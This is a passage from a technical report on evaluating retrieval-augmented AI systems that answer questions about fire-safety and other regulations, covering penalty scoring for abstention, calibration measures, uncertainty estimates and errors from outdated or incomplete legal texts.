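Ordinary accuracy gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score of zero. A guess then costs nothing, and a system that always guesses can only gain. A fairer score gives +1 for a correct answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the chance that an answer is correct is p, the expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p)

Answering pays only if this is above zero, which means

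p > k / (k + 1)

With k = 1, the system should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold is 80% for k = 4, 90% for k = 9 and 99% for k = 99.

Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which system scores higher. When given both fire provisions, Qwen3-32B was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, at 86.1% against 85.2%, but it answered 9.5% of the questions wrongly, compared with 1.3% for GPT-4o. With a penalty of k = 4, GPT-4o scores 0.80 and Qwen3-32B scores 0.48. GPT-4o scores higher for any k above about 0.1.

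Choosing k requires a judgement about harm. A wrong answer about whether a building needs sprinklers may do far more harm than a wrong answer about which form to submit, so a single k for a whole test will be too lenient for some questions and too strict for others. Abstaining can also do harm, by adding an engineer's fee or a week's delay. If each abstention carries a penalty c, the threshold falls to (k − c)/(k + 1). With k = 4 and c = 0.5, the system should answer above 70% confidence instead of 80%. The rule also assumes that the system's confidence is accurate, which needs a separate test.

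### Three commercial products

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, applied the rule to three products in August 2026. They credit the analysis behind it to Kalai and colleagues. They collected one web page for each of 1,000 trivia questions and uploaded the same pages to each product. For 18 questions, the page turned out not to contain the answer, and they kept these as a test of abstention. They asked every question three times, so each product had 54 abstention trials. They also ran GPT-5.4 without any documents. The penalty score uses k = 4 and counts any answer to an unanswerable question as wrong, even if it is true.

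| System | Underlying model | Correct, all questions | Abstained | Correct when it answered | Answered the unanswerable | Penalty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| No documents | GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | Not applicable | −1.933 |

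The products were almost equally reliable when they answered, but they differed in how often they answered without evidence. Google's product answered 53 of the 54 unanswerable trials and had the highest ordinary accuracy, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the product least likely to decline to answer when its documents lacked the answer.

All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but they have published their logs, and their own product did not come first. They instructed OpenAI's and Google's products to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but not CustomGPT.ai's, because its platform does not accept such an instruction with each question. This should have put CustomGPT.ai's product at a disadvantage on the 18 unanswerable questions, yet it answered the fewest. It answered three and OpenAI's answered four, a difference that could easily be chance. The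 gap between Google's product and the other two is too large to be easily explained by chance.

OpenAI's product looks better than CustomGPT.ai's when over-refusal is counted. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained 289 times on questions that the uploaded pages could answer, or in about 10% of those trials, compared with about 2% for OpenAI's. Do Rosario and colleagues found that 258 of the 289 abstentions had no citations, and conclude that the product declines when its search returns nothing. That is plausible, but citations are attached to the answer, so a reply that declines may have none simply because it makes no claims.

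If the search returned no evidence, the model was right to abstain and the search was at fault. An evaluator should therefore record whether the evidence was in the index and whether it reached the model. The search needs improving if it missed evidence that was in the index, and the model or prompt needs improving if the model ignored evidence it received.

### Guessing rates without documents

Current models differ just as widely when they have no documents at all. The testing firm behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks models questions on subjects including law, health and engineering, and calculates

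guessing rate = wrong answers / all answers that are not fully correct

Artificial Analysis calculates its "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. This total excludes correct answers, so a model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a rate of 100%.

At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the time, answering 68% of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions, which gives a guessing rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it was right on only about 59% and wrong on about 5%. It had the higher net score, despite answering fewer questions correctly,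 because it guessed less.

The net score is the penalty rule with k = 1. With k = 4, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 40 and Claude Fable 5.1 about −20, lower than a model that declined every question. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on the same test, but that ranking does not show how often each model guesses.

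These rates are a poor guide to what a model will do with retrieved passages. In the product test by Do Rosario and colleagues, GPT-5.4 without documents was wrong on about 55% of questions and declined 16%, a guessing rate of 78%. On the unanswerable questions, the same model inside OpenAI's search product gave six wrong answers and declined 42 times, a rate of 12.5%. The second figure comes from few questions, but the gap is very large. Search can therefore make a model abstain much more often, but it does not always do so. Google's product had a rate of 95% on the same questions. An organisation needs to test the complete system with its own documents and prompt.

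### Should a correct answer from memory count as a failure?

Do Rosario and colleagues, like Chae and colleagues, count a correct answer from memory as a failure. Answers from memory can't be checked against the documents, and they were much less reliable in the product test. Of the 74 answers the products gave to the unanswerable questions, 29 (39%) were false, compared with only 2% to 3% of their answers overall. A user who saw an unsupported answer beside a supported one might not be able to tell which was riskier.

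A model's memory of a regulation is even less reliable after the regulation is amended. In 2022, South Korea split its national fire safety code into separate performance and technical codes. Chae and colleagues report that models trained on older text, such as GPT-4o, often output the obsolete standards.

However, 45 of the 74 answers were true. Someone who needs a rule urgently and has no other source may be better off with an answer that is probably right than with none. No model can interpret a regulation without some outside knowledge, such as what a corridor is, so it is unclear how much parametric knowledge a strict ban should exclude. The strict count also penalizes a model that recalls the rule as much as one that invents it.

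Whether true answers from memory count as correct affects the rankings in the product test. With k = 9, CustomGPT.ai's product scores 0.645 and Google's 0.588. If such answers counted as correct, the scores would be 0.665 and 0.698, putting Google's product ahead. With k = 1, the same change would move Google's product above OpenAI's into first place. The statement by Do Rosario and colleagues that OpenAI's product leads at every penalty they tried therefore depends on how they count a few dozen true answers.

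An evaluator can report true and false unsupported answers separately instead of giving only one number. The false answers show how often the system misinformed users during the test. The combined count shows how often it answered without support from its documents, which better indicates what may happen after a rule is amended. For safety rules, the combined count should decide whether a system passes. However, if the system states that the documents do not contain the rule and marks what follows as unverified general knowledge, the evaluator could count the reply as an abstention, as long as the added claim is true.

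### Detecting insufficient evidence

A system could also check its evidence before it answers. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved passages sufficient if they contain all the information needed for a definite answer. In their example, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

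Unlike context recall, this check needs no reference answer, so a system can run it on live questions. Joren and colleagues had people label 115 sets of questions and passages, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro do the same. With one worked example in the prompt, its labels matched the human labels 93% of the time. An entailment model's labels matched 83% of the time, even though it was also given the reference answer.

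Joren and colleagues used the labels to study the strongest models of 2024. The models did well when the passages were sufficient, but when the passages were insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. They still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of the insufficient cases, sometimes because the passages filled a gap in the model's knowledge. Blocking every answer in those cases would therefore have removed many correct ones.

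To keep more of the correct answers, Joren and colleagues trained a small separate model to decide whether the system should answer, using the sufficiency label and the main model's confidence. Among the questions the system answered, the share answered correctly rose by 2% to 10%. Developers can adjust the threshold to reduce errors, but the system then answers fewer questions. An organisation that counts unsupported answers as failures has less use for the confidence signal, and could have the system abstain whenever the label is "insufficient". Training Mistral 3 itself to abstain was less successful, because it declined more often but also gave fewer correct answers.

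The definition allows passages that support a wrong answer, because the check has to work without knowing the right one. This limits its value for regulations. Article 2 alone is insufficient for the petitioner's question, and a careful judge can tell because the article refers to Article 119. But if the search returns only the first sentence of Article 119, the passages seem to give a complete rule for measuring a balcony, and the judge has no reason to suspect an exception.

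A program could list every provision that the retrieved passages cite, using links like those Chae and colleagues collected, and then fetch the missing ones or name them in the abstention. It would miss an exemption in a separate article that none of the retrieved passages mentions. To catch those exemptions, developers would need to link each general rule to its exceptions when they build the index.

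## Whether stated uncertainty matches actual error

Under the penalty rule, a system answers only when its confidence is above a set threshold, such as 80%. This works only if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration is this match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

### Signals of doubt

A system can hedge its answer with words such as "probably", or it can state a probability, such as 90%. Software can also calculate a separate confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned to each word, the disagreement among several answers to the same question, or the similarity between the question and the retrieved passages. These signals can conflict. For example, a model might state a rule without hedging, give 70% when asked for its confidence, and answer differently in three of ten attempts.

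Doubt also has different causes, and they call for different responses.

| Cause of doubt | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the passages | The search finds both decrees, but the model is unsure how they combine. | A closer reading |
| The completeness of the search | The search finds Article 2 but misses Article 119. | Another search |
| Ambiguity in the rule | The balcony exception covers anything "similar" to a balcony, which may or may not include an open corridor. | A ruling from the fire agency |

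A petitioner who reads "70% confident" cannot tell exactly what the figure means. Ambiguity in a question or rule also distorts measurements of uncertainty. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) reports that common uncertainty scores become much less reliable when medical questions are vague. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a separate signal for ambiguity made errors easier to predict, but it did not test questions with retrieved passages, and those passages can be ambiguous too. In a regulatory test, the reference answer may adopt one reading of an unclear rule. A system that reasonably gives that reading a 50% chance will then look underconfident.

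### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a system answers 100 questions about fire rules.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
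| 0.6 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10. The system was overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, but ECE does not depend on the direction of the error. Overconfidence is usually worse in answers about safety rules. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer loses k = 4 points, the 60 answers given at 0.9 confidence should average 0.5 points each. They average 0, because 48 were correct and 12 were wrong (48 − 4 × 12 = 0).

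If the system gave every answer a confidence of 0.76, ECE would be zero, since 76 of the 100 answers are correct. But identical scores would not help a reviewer decide which answers to check, so evaluators need other measures too.

The Brier score is the average of (stated confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. An evaluator can also plot a curve of error against the share of questions answered, adding answers from most to least confident. The last row below is one point on that curve.

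| | Original | 0.76 every time | Corrected to 0.8 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.190 | 0.182 | 0.180 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Error when answering 60 questions | 20% | 24% | 20% |

The constant 0.76 scores better than the original on both the Brier score and ECE, although it does not distinguish between individual answers. The curve is probably the most practical measure for an organisation because it shows how many questions staff would have to handle to reduce the error rate. Here, staff would have to take over 40 of the 100 questions to reduce the error rate on the rest from 24% to 20%.

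ECE is also unreliable on small tests. If a perfectly calibrated system answered 100 questions, with ten in each of ten bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.10. Many regulatory tests so far have had 200 questions or fewer.

A low ECE can also hide underconfidence on one kind of question and overconfidence on another. Suppose a system states a confidence of 0.8 for every answer to a test with equal numbers of questions about definitions and exceptions, and gets 95% of the definitions and 65% of the exceptions right. Its ECE is zero because its overall accuracy is 80%, but it is overconfident by 15 percentage points on the exceptions. Evaluators should therefore measure calibration separately for questions that depend on exceptions or on several provisions.

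### Stated confidence with retrieved passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four small open models to answer general-knowledge questions from three retrieved Wikipedia passages and state their confidence. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and search method. They cite earlier work that treats anything above 0.25 as unsatisfactory.

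To find the cause, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models the right passage alone, then added two unhelpful ones. Irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence without making their answers more accurate. Passages supporting a wrong answer left confidence about the same but led to more wrong answers, which increased ECE by about a third.

Training the models on about 2,000 examples improved calibration, but one principle behind the training, that a model should fall back on its parametric knowledge when passages conflict, is questionable for regulations. If the search returned both an old threshold and its amended version, a model trained this way might prefer the old one. A regulatory system should report the conflict and check which text is in force.

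*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares training with a correction that takes less compute and rescales all of a model's confidences by a formula. Rescaling reduced ECE from 0.357 to between 0.166 and 0.185, but 53% to 69% of wrong answers still had high confidence. Training reduced ECE to 0.036 and the share of overconfident wrong answers to 3.2%. But only 27.4% of the trained model's answers exactly matched the reference, so a well-calibrated model does not necessarily give good answers.

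### Disagreement among repeated answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The software asks the same question several times, groups answers that an entailment model considers equivalent, and calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers measure the floor to the centreline, two to the inner wall and one to the outer edge, the entropy is 0.80. It is zero if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ.

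*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that the score also rises when a question has several valid answers, so a high value does not always indicate doubt. If a manager asks for one duty concerning fire extinguishers, "inspect them monthly" and "service them yearly" are both right but fall into different groups, which raises the score.

Low semantic entropy can be more dangerous than high semantic entropy. *Semantic Energy* (2025) notes that semantic entropy is zero when a model repeats the same wrong answer. Retrieval makes this more likely because every attempt may use the same bad passages. In an example from *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026), a model was asked which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the search kept returning text about Ramesses II, and the model answered "Ramesses II"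 all five times.

Julka had GPT-4o-mini answer questions from six medical and general-knowledge test sets five times each. With ordinary embedding search, 59% of the wrong answers showed no disagreement across the five attempts. With a system that also searched a graph of the things named in the documents, 42% did. More attempts helped only a little. On one set, going from five attempts to twenty lowered the share of embedding-search errors with no disagreement from 79% to 68%.

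Julka recommends three checks: whether the answers agree, whether the passages support the answer, and whether the retrieved graph connects the subject of the question to the answer. Accepting only answers that passed all three raised accuracy from 69.7% to 91.9%, but just 7.7% of answers passed.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The published percentages are consistent with the rule accepting 86 answers, 79 of them correct. Of the 86, 48 appear to come from the clinical questions that Julka used to set the thresholds, where the system was already right 94.6% of the time. On the other five sets, the rule seems to have accepted only 38 of 894 answers, and 31 of those (82%) were correct. That is better than the 63% accuracy without the rule, but seven errors among 38 supposedly low-risk answers would be too many for a safety regulator.

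Flagging empty search results is a simpler check that may catch some of these errors. When Julka restricted the system to graph search, the model gave 48 wrong clinical answers that showed no disagreement. It had answered all 48 from memory after the search returned nothing, so the flag would have caught them all.

### Five axioms for uncertainty

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five axioms for how an uncertainty score should change when a model receives a passage.

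| The model's answer | The passage | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Supports it | Fall |
| Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise |
| Changes | Contradicts the old answer and supports the new one | Fall |
| Changes | Supports the old answer and contradicts the new one | Rise |
| Stays the same | Is irrelevant | Stay about the same |

The tests covered seven scores on two older open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using 3,000 questions from each of three general-knowledge sets. Each model answered every question ten times. The table gives average uncertainty on one of the sets. This version of semantic entropy uses the models' word probabilities, so its values are higher than those from the formula above. The eigenvalue score is roughly a count of distinct meanings.

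| Model and score | No passage | Irrelevant passage | Right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, semantic entropy | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.19 |
| Mistral, semantic entropy | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.26 |
| Mistral, eigenvalue score | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

An irrelevant passage reduced Mistral's eigenvalue score exactly as much as the right passage did. With Llama 2, semantic entropy rose slightly when an irrelevant passage left the answer unchanged, so the overall fall in entropy must have come from questions where the passage changed the answer. On those questions, the model apparently took a new answer from the irrelevant text, or was at least swayed by it, and became more consistent.

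The uncertainty scores generally fell when they should have, but they often failed to rise. With passages from an embedding search, Llama 2's semantic entropy rose in only 32% to 36% of cases where the model kept a wrong answer, and in 29% to 55% of cases where it switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Soudani and colleagues conclude that no existing score satisfies all five axioms.

Part of this test is too harsh because it assumes that the passage contradicts any answer that differs from the reference answer. A search can return a passage that supports the wrong answer, and the axioms then require uncertainty to fall. The results for cases where Llama 2 was given the right passage are a fairer test. Semantic entropy fell only from 4.39 to 4.11 when the model kept a wrong answer, which could be chance. It fell from 4.83 to 3.69 when the model abandoned a right answer, which is clearly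 the wrong direction. The scores also failed to rise in a version of the test that used an entailment model instead of reference answers.

Soudani and colleagues propose multiplying the uncertainty score by

1.20 − 0.05 × a − 0.05 × b − 0.90 × c

where a is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, b is the passage's support for the earlier answer, and c is its support for the final answer. All three range from 0 to 1. If the answer stays the same and has full support, the multiplier is 0.20. If it stays the same and has no support, the multiplier is 1.15. Nearly all of the correction therefore comes from a grounding check. It raised semantic entropy's AUROC by 6 to 9 points, but uncertainty still failed to rise in at least half of the cases where the model kept a wrong answer.

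The axioms also assume that passages are accurate and do not conflict, which is often untrue of regulations. If the search returns Article 119 without its balcony exception, the passage supports the wrong answer to a question about a balcony. A score that obeyed the axioms would then indicate more confidence in that wrong answer.

### Methods that take account of retrieval

One response is to vary the search as well as the answer. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, test systems that search several times before answering. Their method returns to one step and rewords the query, prompts the model to treat its earlier evidence as unhelpful, or prompts it to check the final answer. Confidence is the share of the new answers that match the original. The method had an average AUROC of 0.82, about 5% better than the best alternative,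 and needed about three repeat answers instead of ten. For the windowless floor, a reworded query might find Article 119 and change the answer, which would lower the confidence score, but only if Article 119 were in the index.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treat supported and unsupported claims differently:

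P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being supported by the retrieved passages, a 95% chance of being true if supported, and a 40% chance of being true if not. Its probability of being true is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 84%. For long answers, the method estimates the chance that an unsupported claim is true from the probability the model assigns to the claim without any passages.

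On long answers, some version of this method scored highest for every model tested, though the best version varied. Finding false claims remained difficult. The main version's average precision was only 0.08 to 0.17, so most of the claims it flagged were true. The method's reliance on the model's memory is also a weakness for regulations. Fadeeva and colleagues inserted errors into half of the passages for a set of short questions and found that the model's own knowledge was the best guide to which passages to trust. After an amendment, relying on that knowledge could make the system distrust the new rule.

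Regulations often contain diagrams, which add another source of error. Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, calculate an answer's probability given everything the model received, then without the image, without the passages, and without either. A small trained model combines these probabilities into one score. Its average AUROC was 0.88, but results were mixed when they applied it to answers from a different model. An organisation that updates its language model would need to repeat the test and perhaps the training.

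### Early stopping in the NuScale test

The nuclear question-answering system built by Jeon and colleagues searches in up to four rounds. Before each round after the first, a language model assesses whether the evidence found so far is enough to answer the question, and the search stops if it is.

| Rounds used | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 100% |
| 2 | 13 | 84.6% |
| 3 | 45 | 82.2% |
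| 4 | 129 | 78.3% |

The system was right on 85.5% of the 69 questions where it stopped early and 78.3% of the 129 where it used all four rounds. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the early-stopping mechanism is "well-calibrated". But the 7.2-point difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, so a gap at least this large would appear more than 20% of the time even if stopping early were unrelated to accuracy. Without the eleven questions answered in one round, the gap shrinks to 4.5 points.

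Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that question difficulty also affects the comparison, because simple factual questions tend to finish early. The result does not rule out the system stopping too soon on a few hard questions, since easy ones could have kept the average high. Jeon and colleagues argue that it does, because stopping too soon on hard questions would have reversed the order. The four-round group also includes many judgment questions, where "Yes" is almost always the right answer, and these may have raised its accuracy.

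A large, reliable gap in accuracy between early and late stopping would show only that stopping early helps separate good answers from bad ones. It would not establish calibration, because the system gives no probability to compare with its accuracy. Evaluators could run a better test by making the system continue past the point where it would normally stop and counting how often the extra evidence corrected a wrong answer. They could also compare early and late stopping within each type of question.

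### How readers respond to hedging

An accurate warning helps only if readers act on it. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI system has to pick it out, then asked whether the system had chosen correctly. When participants saw only the system's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong choices and could not tell correct choices from wrong ones.

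The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece and placed hedges only on choices they knew to be wrong. Participants accepted 36% of wrong choices and 74% of correct ones. A real system has no labels showing which of its answers are wrong, so the researchers also placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty. That signal had an AUROC of only about 0.55, and Poelitz and colleagues report that such hedges can do more harm than good. Participants trusted the hedges but did not make better decisions.

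The models could also estimate their uncertainty better than their ordinary responses showed. The word probabilities behind the system's choices implied an average confidence of 0.97, but only 53% of the choices were right. Asking separately for probabilities over the possible pieces reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.44 to 0.15. Yet in ordinary play, the models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions.

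General warnings are even less useful. In an experiment reported in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 400 people received AI advice on logic questions and numerical estimates. A standing disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words both reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some cases, but generally did not help people rely on the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Like stating 0.76 every time, putting a disclaimer under every answer does not show the reader which answers to check.

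None of these experiments involved regulations, and none of the regulatory tests described so far grades how certain an answer sounds. *LLM-Confidence Reranker* (2026) mentions one possible method from 2024, which compares how decisive the wording is with an internal measure of the model's confidence. This method would penalise a model for stating an answer without hedging if it contradicted that answer in half of its attempts. But a model that gave the same wrong answer every time could state it without hedging and receive a full score, so evaluators would still need to compare the wording with actual errors.

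A reader test could measure more directly how hedges affect people's reliance on answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. Half of the answers were wrong, so someone who always relied on them, or always looked the answer up instead, would score zero. A regulator could run the same test on inspectors, using real questions and answers with and without hedges, and penalize reliance on wrong answers about serious hazards more heavily.

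Hedging poses a specific problem in regulations because "may" can express doubt or permission. "You may need to service each extinguisher yearly" could mean the system is unsure of the rule or the duty applies only to some extinguishers. A grader could also mark the sentence as weakening the obligation. It is safer to state the rule in its original terms and explain the doubt in a separate sentence, such as "The search did not return the article on exemptions."

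## Errors that a fully grounded answer can contain

An answer can match its retrieved passages perfectly and still be wrong, because the passages may be out of date, incomplete, miscopied or about something else.

| Error | Example | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Superseded version | The index has a threshold of 1/30, which an amendment has changed to 1/25. | Dated questions, with both versions in the index |
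| Rule that does not apply | A question about a warehouse gets the inspection interval for hospitals. | Paired cases that differ in one condition |
| Exception that the search missed | An answer about a balcony uses only the general rule on floor area. | Paired cases, with and without the balcony |
| Guidance presented as binding | The extracted text has lost the mark that identifies a fire department's advice. | Questions about what is compulsory, graded from the original page |
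| Mistake in the source or scan | The index has 1/20 where the printed decree has 1/30. | Comparison of the index with the official originals |
| Quotation that answers another question | Asked how often to service an extinguisher, the system quotes the rule on monthly inspections. | Paired questions that differ in one word |

### Several versions in one index

A reference can be accurate but out of date. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to an AI coding tool, records an August 2026 check of its references. The check confirmed the identifier of IEEE 1012-2016, a standard on verifying systems and software, but missed that a 2024 edition had already replaced it.

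Deleting old editions from the index would prevent this error, but then the system could not answer questions about the past, such as whether a building met the rules when it opened. Keeping every edition makes it harder for a search to find the right one, because successive editions are nearly identical and so have nearly identical embeddings. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software manuals, in which an ordinary search for a setting in version 2.0 of a program ranked the page for version 2.0 last of seven. Version 2.0 does not have the setting, and the pages for later versions describe it at length.

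They also had a language model write 547 questions about five amended UK Acts, which no legal practitioner reviewed, and put 355 dated versions of the Acts in the index. Ordinary RAG answered 21% to 26% correctly, depending on the language model. Their own system, which records the order of the versions and searches only the relevant one, answered 68% to 75% correctly. Mixed-up versions cannot explain all the difference, because about a third of the questions do not require distinguishing between versions, and ordinary RAG must have failed some of those too. Other questions ask for a list of versions or the date of a change, which a search for similar passages is poorly suited to answer.

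Most of the benefit seems to come from labelling each passage with its version and filtering on the label. In a test on software manuals, a simple filter of this kind scored 85.5%, compared with about 40% for ordinary RAG and 94.4% for the full system. The full system also stores a description of each change between versions, which helps with questions about when a rule changed because the versions themselves may not mention the change.

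Regulators with incomplete archives can still use this approach. When Stuhlmann and colleagues kept only 26% of the software versions, the system identified the exact version that introduced a change in 20% of cases. In 85% of cases, it correctly identified the two surviving versions between which the change occurred.

### Dated questions

The standard French corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022. A system that has only the current tax code will find the right article for a question about 2018 but report the wrong rate. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested for this error with 209 dated questions on less familiar figures in the code. An answer passed if it gave the right article number and the exact value for the date. A program checked both, because an LLM judge might accept a current figure that matched its training data.

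| What the model received | Average score of eleven models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0% |
| The right article, current version only | 2.7% |
| Articles found by search, in the version for the date | 98.3% |

In the last condition, the search finds the most relevant articles, and a program then selects the version of each that was in force on the date in the question. This avoids relying on embeddings to tell the versions apart.

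The gap is so large partly because Cymbler and colleagues removed questions that any of the models could answer from memory and questions whose answer still appeared in the current text. The results therefore apply to questions about law that has changed. If 5% of an organisation's questions were of this kind, a current-only index would lower its overall accuracy by about five points. The search was also easy, since 84% of the questions name the article.

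In the middle condition, the current article lacked the right value for 208 of the 209 questions, so a model that reported the article faithfully would answer them incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.7 still answered 10.5% of the questions correctly, presumably from memory or by working backwards from the current figures. A faithfulness score would generally rate these correct answers lower than the wrong ones.

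*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents 312 questions on German law in which the date is part of a story. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because the rule that lets police do this did not take effect until that August. A language model drafted 697 questions, and legal experts rejected more than half, often because the change in the law made no difference to the answer.

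The table gives the percentage of answers that scored perfectly on the legal outcome, then the percentage that scored perfectly on applying the right version. The first two models answered 115 questions about amendments made after their training. The other three answered 113 questions that depend on an older version.

| Model | Memory only | Web search | Search limited to law in force on the date |
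|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0 / 13.9 | 47.0 / 16.5 | 83.5 / 74.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.4 / 5.2 | 63.5 / 55.7 | 87.0 / 70.4 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6 / 34.5 | 46.9 / 45.1 | 72.6 / 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 / 15.0 | 63.7 / 62.8 | 78.8 / 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 / 12.4 | 39.8 / 15.0 | 50.4 / 47.8 |

Grading only the outcome would hide many version errors. When ChatGPT-5.1 answered from memory, it reached the right outcome 40% of the time, but none of its answers had fully correct reasoning. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can apply the wrong law and still reach the right outcome by chance. Evaluators should separately grade whether the answer uses the right version of the law, or ask for a figure that differs between versions.

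Web search was a less reliable remedy than the date filter. It did significantly worse on questions about events before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because web searches favour recent pages. Agents that run their own searches may also leave dates out of their queries, and Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, found that agents rarely included them when researching Chinese law, even though the same facts can lead to opposite probation decisions under the 2009 and 2023 texts of one article. Without search, the models they tested recited the 2021 and 2022 versions of laws more accurately than older or newer ones.

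The test conditions also favoured the date filter. Every German question contains a date that a simple program can extract, but a building manager may not think to mention one. A real case can also have several dates, such as those of a permit, an inspection and a fire, and someone has to know which date determines the rule that applies.

### When an old rule still applies

Suppose a 2021 rule requires sprinklers in all hotels but lets hotels licensed earlier follow the 2015 rule. The owner of a hotel licensed in 2018 needs both texts. A filter that retrieves only current law excludes the 2015 rule, and one that retrieves only the law in force in 2018 excludes the 2021 clause that lets the hotel keep following the older rule.

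*TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in a set of 12,000 synthetic questions in Korean on law, university regulations, company policy and terms of service. One category covers people who are still allowed to follow an older rule, such as students who enrolled before a change in graduation requirements. Others cover temporary emergency rules and questions that don't state the date. The answer to each question is in one version of a document, and the index also contains similar versions that do not apply.

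The test mainly measures search. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a system places the right documents near the top of its first five results.

| Keyword search with | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| No use of dates | 0.21 |
| Removal of documents with the wrong effective date | 0.17 |
| A combined score for similarity and date | 0.28 |
| A filter that uses the correct dates from the answer key | 0.33 |

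Removing documents by date made the results worse, which seems to conflict with Prior and colleagues' advice to treat the date as a hard constraint. This is probably because the questions differ. In the German set, the law in force on the date of the events decides the case, while some of the Korean questions depend on a rule that still applies to the party in question but has expired for everyone else. A strict filter would also discard the right document if the program misread its date.

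Even the filter with the correct dates scored just 0.33, so dates are only part of the problem. Some questions are very short, such as one asking what grade average a student needs to avoid probation, and may match many of the invented policies. Real regulations with their amendment histories would be a better test.

### Paired cases

The benchmarks above mostly vary the date. To test other conditions, such as the type of building, evaluators can write two cases that differ only in one fact that changes the answer. They can turn the windowless floor example into such a pair, assuming that the balcony exception applies and the floor has 34 square metres of qualifying openings.

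| | Without a balcony | With a balcony 2 metres deep and 30 metres long |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 1,015 m² | 1,030 m², since 15 of the balcony's 60 m² count |
| Threshold (1/30) | 33.8 m² | 34.3 m² |
| Windowless floor? | No | Yes |

If the search misses the exception and the system assumes that balconies add nothing, it will answer "No" both times. It gets half the questions right, so evaluators should give credit only for complete pairs:

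pair accuracy = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

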